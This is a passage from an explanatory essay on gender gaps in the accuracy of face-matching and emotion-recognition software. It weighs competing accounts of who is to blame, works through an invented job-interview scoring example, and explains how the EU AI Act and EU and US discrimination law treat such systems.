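Albiero and Bowyer make the case most directly, though they studied face matching. In their 2020 paper, they ask whether the technology is sexist and answer that women's lower accuracy seems largely due to biology and hairstyle conventions, "not to face recognition methods and training datasets". Their main evidence was that, with the same network, women's extra false non-matches disappeared when about as much of the face was visible in women's test pictures as in men's.

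The best argument for this view is that misidentifying the cause leads to the wrong fix. People and software tend to make more mistakes with pictures that show less of the face, because those pictures contain less information. A company that assumed the cause was a shortage of pictures of women might spend a year collecting more, and its software might still misread women with long fringes. If annotators caused the gap, adding pictures labelled the same way could entrench it.

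The claim that the methods are not to blame is weak. Developers decide how tightly to crop a face, which pictures to train on and whether the software should give an answer when hair covers half the face. They know that many women have long hair, so it is predictable that a system that can't handle it will fail on many women. Albiero and colleagues (2021) suggest training face matchers to allow for differences in visible skin, which could make them equally accurate on women and men. If so, the existing method is part of the cause of the gap.

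The 2021 paper is also more cautious about blame, describing both views without choosing between them. It concludes that the field should seek more equal accuracy whichever view is right.

### The argument from harm

Suppose a company rejects a woman because its software misread her face. Even if her fringe caused the error, she still doesn't get the job. She can't easily avoid the error, since she probably doesn't know what the software responds to. If many employers buy the same product, it may misread her in the same way every time, whereas different human interviewers at least make different mistakes.

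A woman may not be free to change her appearance. *Facial Recognition*, a case study from Stanford University's Gendered Innovations project, cites research that women use make-up to fit cultural norms of femininity. If an employer expects make-up and its software is worse at reading faces with make-up, a woman may lose out whether or not she wears it. The case study treats make-up as something designers should plan for, and describes a proposal to use pictures of the same people with and without it.

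It also describes audits which suggest that companies can correct unequal accuracy when someone exposes it. *Gender Shades* reported that commercial gender classifiers misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women. A later audit found that the three companies it had tested had all improved, and that Microsoft's error rate for these women was below 2%. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, had accuracy gaps of 31 and 23 percentage points between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. These results concern gender classification, not emotion recognition, but they count against the idea that unequal accuracy simply reflects how people look.

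Judging only by harm has problems too, because a measured gap doesn't always mean anyone is worse off. The gap may come from the mix of expressions in the test pictures or from skewed labels, and someone has to investigate the cause to rule these out. Errors also harm men, so concern about harm is a reason to reduce errors for everyone. Closing a gap by making the software worse for men would help nobody.

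A reasonable test of blame is whether developers could have foreseen the errors and prevented them without excessive effort or expense. They can easily foresee that people will have long hair, make-up or beards. If women's faces are slightly more alike than men's, and no method can fully correct for this, developers of face-matching software would be less to blame for the false matches that remain. They would still have to decide whether the software was good enough to use.

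Albiero and Bowyer's defence, which rests on hairstyles and anatomy, is harder to apply to emotion recognition. The best-supported explanation for missed anger in women is that the training data contain too few images of angry women, which developers can check by counting. Annotation bias may also contribute, and developers can at least test for it.

A fix can also shift errors onto other people. Gendered Innovations describes a European project that raised the accuracy of emotion recognition from video and sound from 77.4% to 81.5% by having the system recognise gender as well. But in a test of four commercial services, gender classifiers were right about 98.3% of cisgender women, 87.3% of transgender women and 70.5% of transgender men, and wrong about everyone who identified as agender, genderqueer or non-binary. An emotion recognition system that relied on such a classifier could become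 more accurate on average but less accurate for the groups whose gender it often gets wrong.

### What different errors cost in a job interview

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because some errors do more harm than others. In an invented example, an employer's software scores one frame per second of a ten-minute recorded interview. Each candidate looks neutral in 480 of the 600 frames and smiles in 60. A candidate loses 1 point for each smiling frame the software misses, 2 points for each neutral frame it labels "sad" and 5 for each one it labels "angry".

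| Error | Frames at risk | Error rate | Frames misread | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a woman's smile | 60 | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| Reading a neutral woman as sad | 480 | 5% | 24 | 48 |
| Reading a neutral man as angry | 480 | 5% | 24 | 120 |

If the software also misses 10% of the man's smiling frames, it makes 30 of these mistakes about each candidate. It is equally accurate on both candidates' smiling and neutral frames, so it passes equal opportunity for those two expressions. But it fails equalised odds, and the woman loses 54 points while the man loses 126. An employer who minded sadness more than anger could reverse the result by taking 5 points off for "sad" and 2 for "angry", in which case the woman would lose 126 points and the man 54.

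Missing a smile has little effect in this example, partly because candidates smile only briefly. Neutral frames are so common that even a low error rate produces many mistakes. A developer who wants to know whether an interview tool treats women fairly should check how it handles their neutral faces as well as whether it recognises their smiles.

The detector that Denton and colleagues tested wrongly detected a smile more often with women than with men. In most interviews, this error would probably raise a woman's score, but it could hurt her if she seemed to be smiling while she described a serious problem at work.

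Reading a neutral man as angry could have worse consequences outside an interview. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of police body cameras that analyse a person's face, posture and movement to assess whether they are likely to start a fight. If the software mistakes a heavy brow for a lowered one, as people can, men would be at greater risk from this error.

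### Uses and evidence of harm

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list many uses of emotion recognition, including recruitment, monitoring employees' boredom, checking pupils' attention, detecting depression and screening crowds at big events. Gendered Innovations also mentions hiring as a use of facial recognition, a term it also applies to emotion analysis. These lists don't show how many employers use such software or how much weight they give its results.

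In one of the clearest individual cases in the Gendered Innovations study, face-matching security software failed to confirm a transgender Uber driver's identity, and the driver had to travel two hours to a local office. The emotion recognition tests in the earlier sections counted wrong labels but did not follow what happened to people after a company or public body misread them, so they don't show how often women have lost a job or anything else because of such errors.

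### What the EU prohibits

An employer in the European Union could not legally use the interview software in the example. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers recruitment and probation periods, according to HCAMag's news report on the Commission's guidelines, *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

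The Act's preamble gives several reasons for the ban: expressions vary between cultures and situations, the systems have limited reliability, employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, and the results may be discriminatory. But the ban does not depend on a gender gap, so it would still apply to a system that was equally accurate on women and men.

The definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or typing patterns, so it excludes software that infers emotion from the content of a text. According to the European Commission, emotion recognition includes inferring that a person is happy because they are smiling, or that an employee is unhappy because they are not, but does not include just observing a smile. Pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so a pain detector like those Green and colleagues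 tested would fall outside these rules.

An interview tool that only counted smiles might therefore fall outside the ban, even if it missed more smiles in one sex than in the other. It would still be regulated, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates (*Annex III*, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### What permitted systems must do, and when

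The same list makes emotion recognition high-risk wherever it is legal. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* give examples besides police body cameras, such as monitoring the mood of a concert audience, detecting anger in callers to a call centre and tracking a user's mood with a smart watch. A call centre may use such software on its customers, but it would normally be illegal to use it to infer employees' emotions.

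Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. This duty depends on a bias's likely effects, so it applies whether the bias comes from hair, labels or a shortage of pictures. High-risk systems also need risk management and human oversight. The Act does not specify how large a gender gap is acceptable, so providers and regulators will have to judge that for each use.

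These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and the other systems in Annex III. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Until then, providers can keep selling new units of the same model without complying. Systems intended for public authorities, such as police forces, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

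People will often have a right to know about the software sooner. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* requires organisations that use a permitted emotion recognition system to tell the people it analyses that the system is in use. The amendment did not postpone this duty, so it starts on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

The amendment also makes it easier to investigate the causes of a gap. Companies may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission now extends to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI systems.

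The Commission's draft guidelines do not treat gender as sensitive data in this sense, so comparing errors on men and women shouldn't require the special permission, although ordinary data protection rules still apply. Comparing women of different ethnic origins would require it. That comparison matters because an average for all women can hide a much larger gap for some of them.

### Unequal results with an innocent cause

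European discrimination law separates the effect of a practice from the intention behind it. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Directive 2004/113/EC applies the same test to goods and services, which could cover call-centre customers.

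An employer could not defend using a smile-counting tool merely by pointing out that hair or make-up caused the unequal results. Choosing good staff is a legitimate aim, but the employer would have to explain why counting smiles was an appropriate and necessary way to do it. The cause could still affect the outcome. For example, if asking candidates to move their hair off their faces would remove the gap, the employer would find it harder to argue that the original procedure was necessary.

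A rejected candidate will rarely have the accuracy figures to prove any of this. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. The documentation could include bias tests, so these bodies may be better placed than individuals to discover a gender gap.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act follows a similar principle for employment. If a selection method disadvantages one sex, the employer must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, even if nobody intended the disadvantage. Even then, a candidate can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally useful method with less unequal results. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but did not repeal the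 statute or take away candidates' right to sue.
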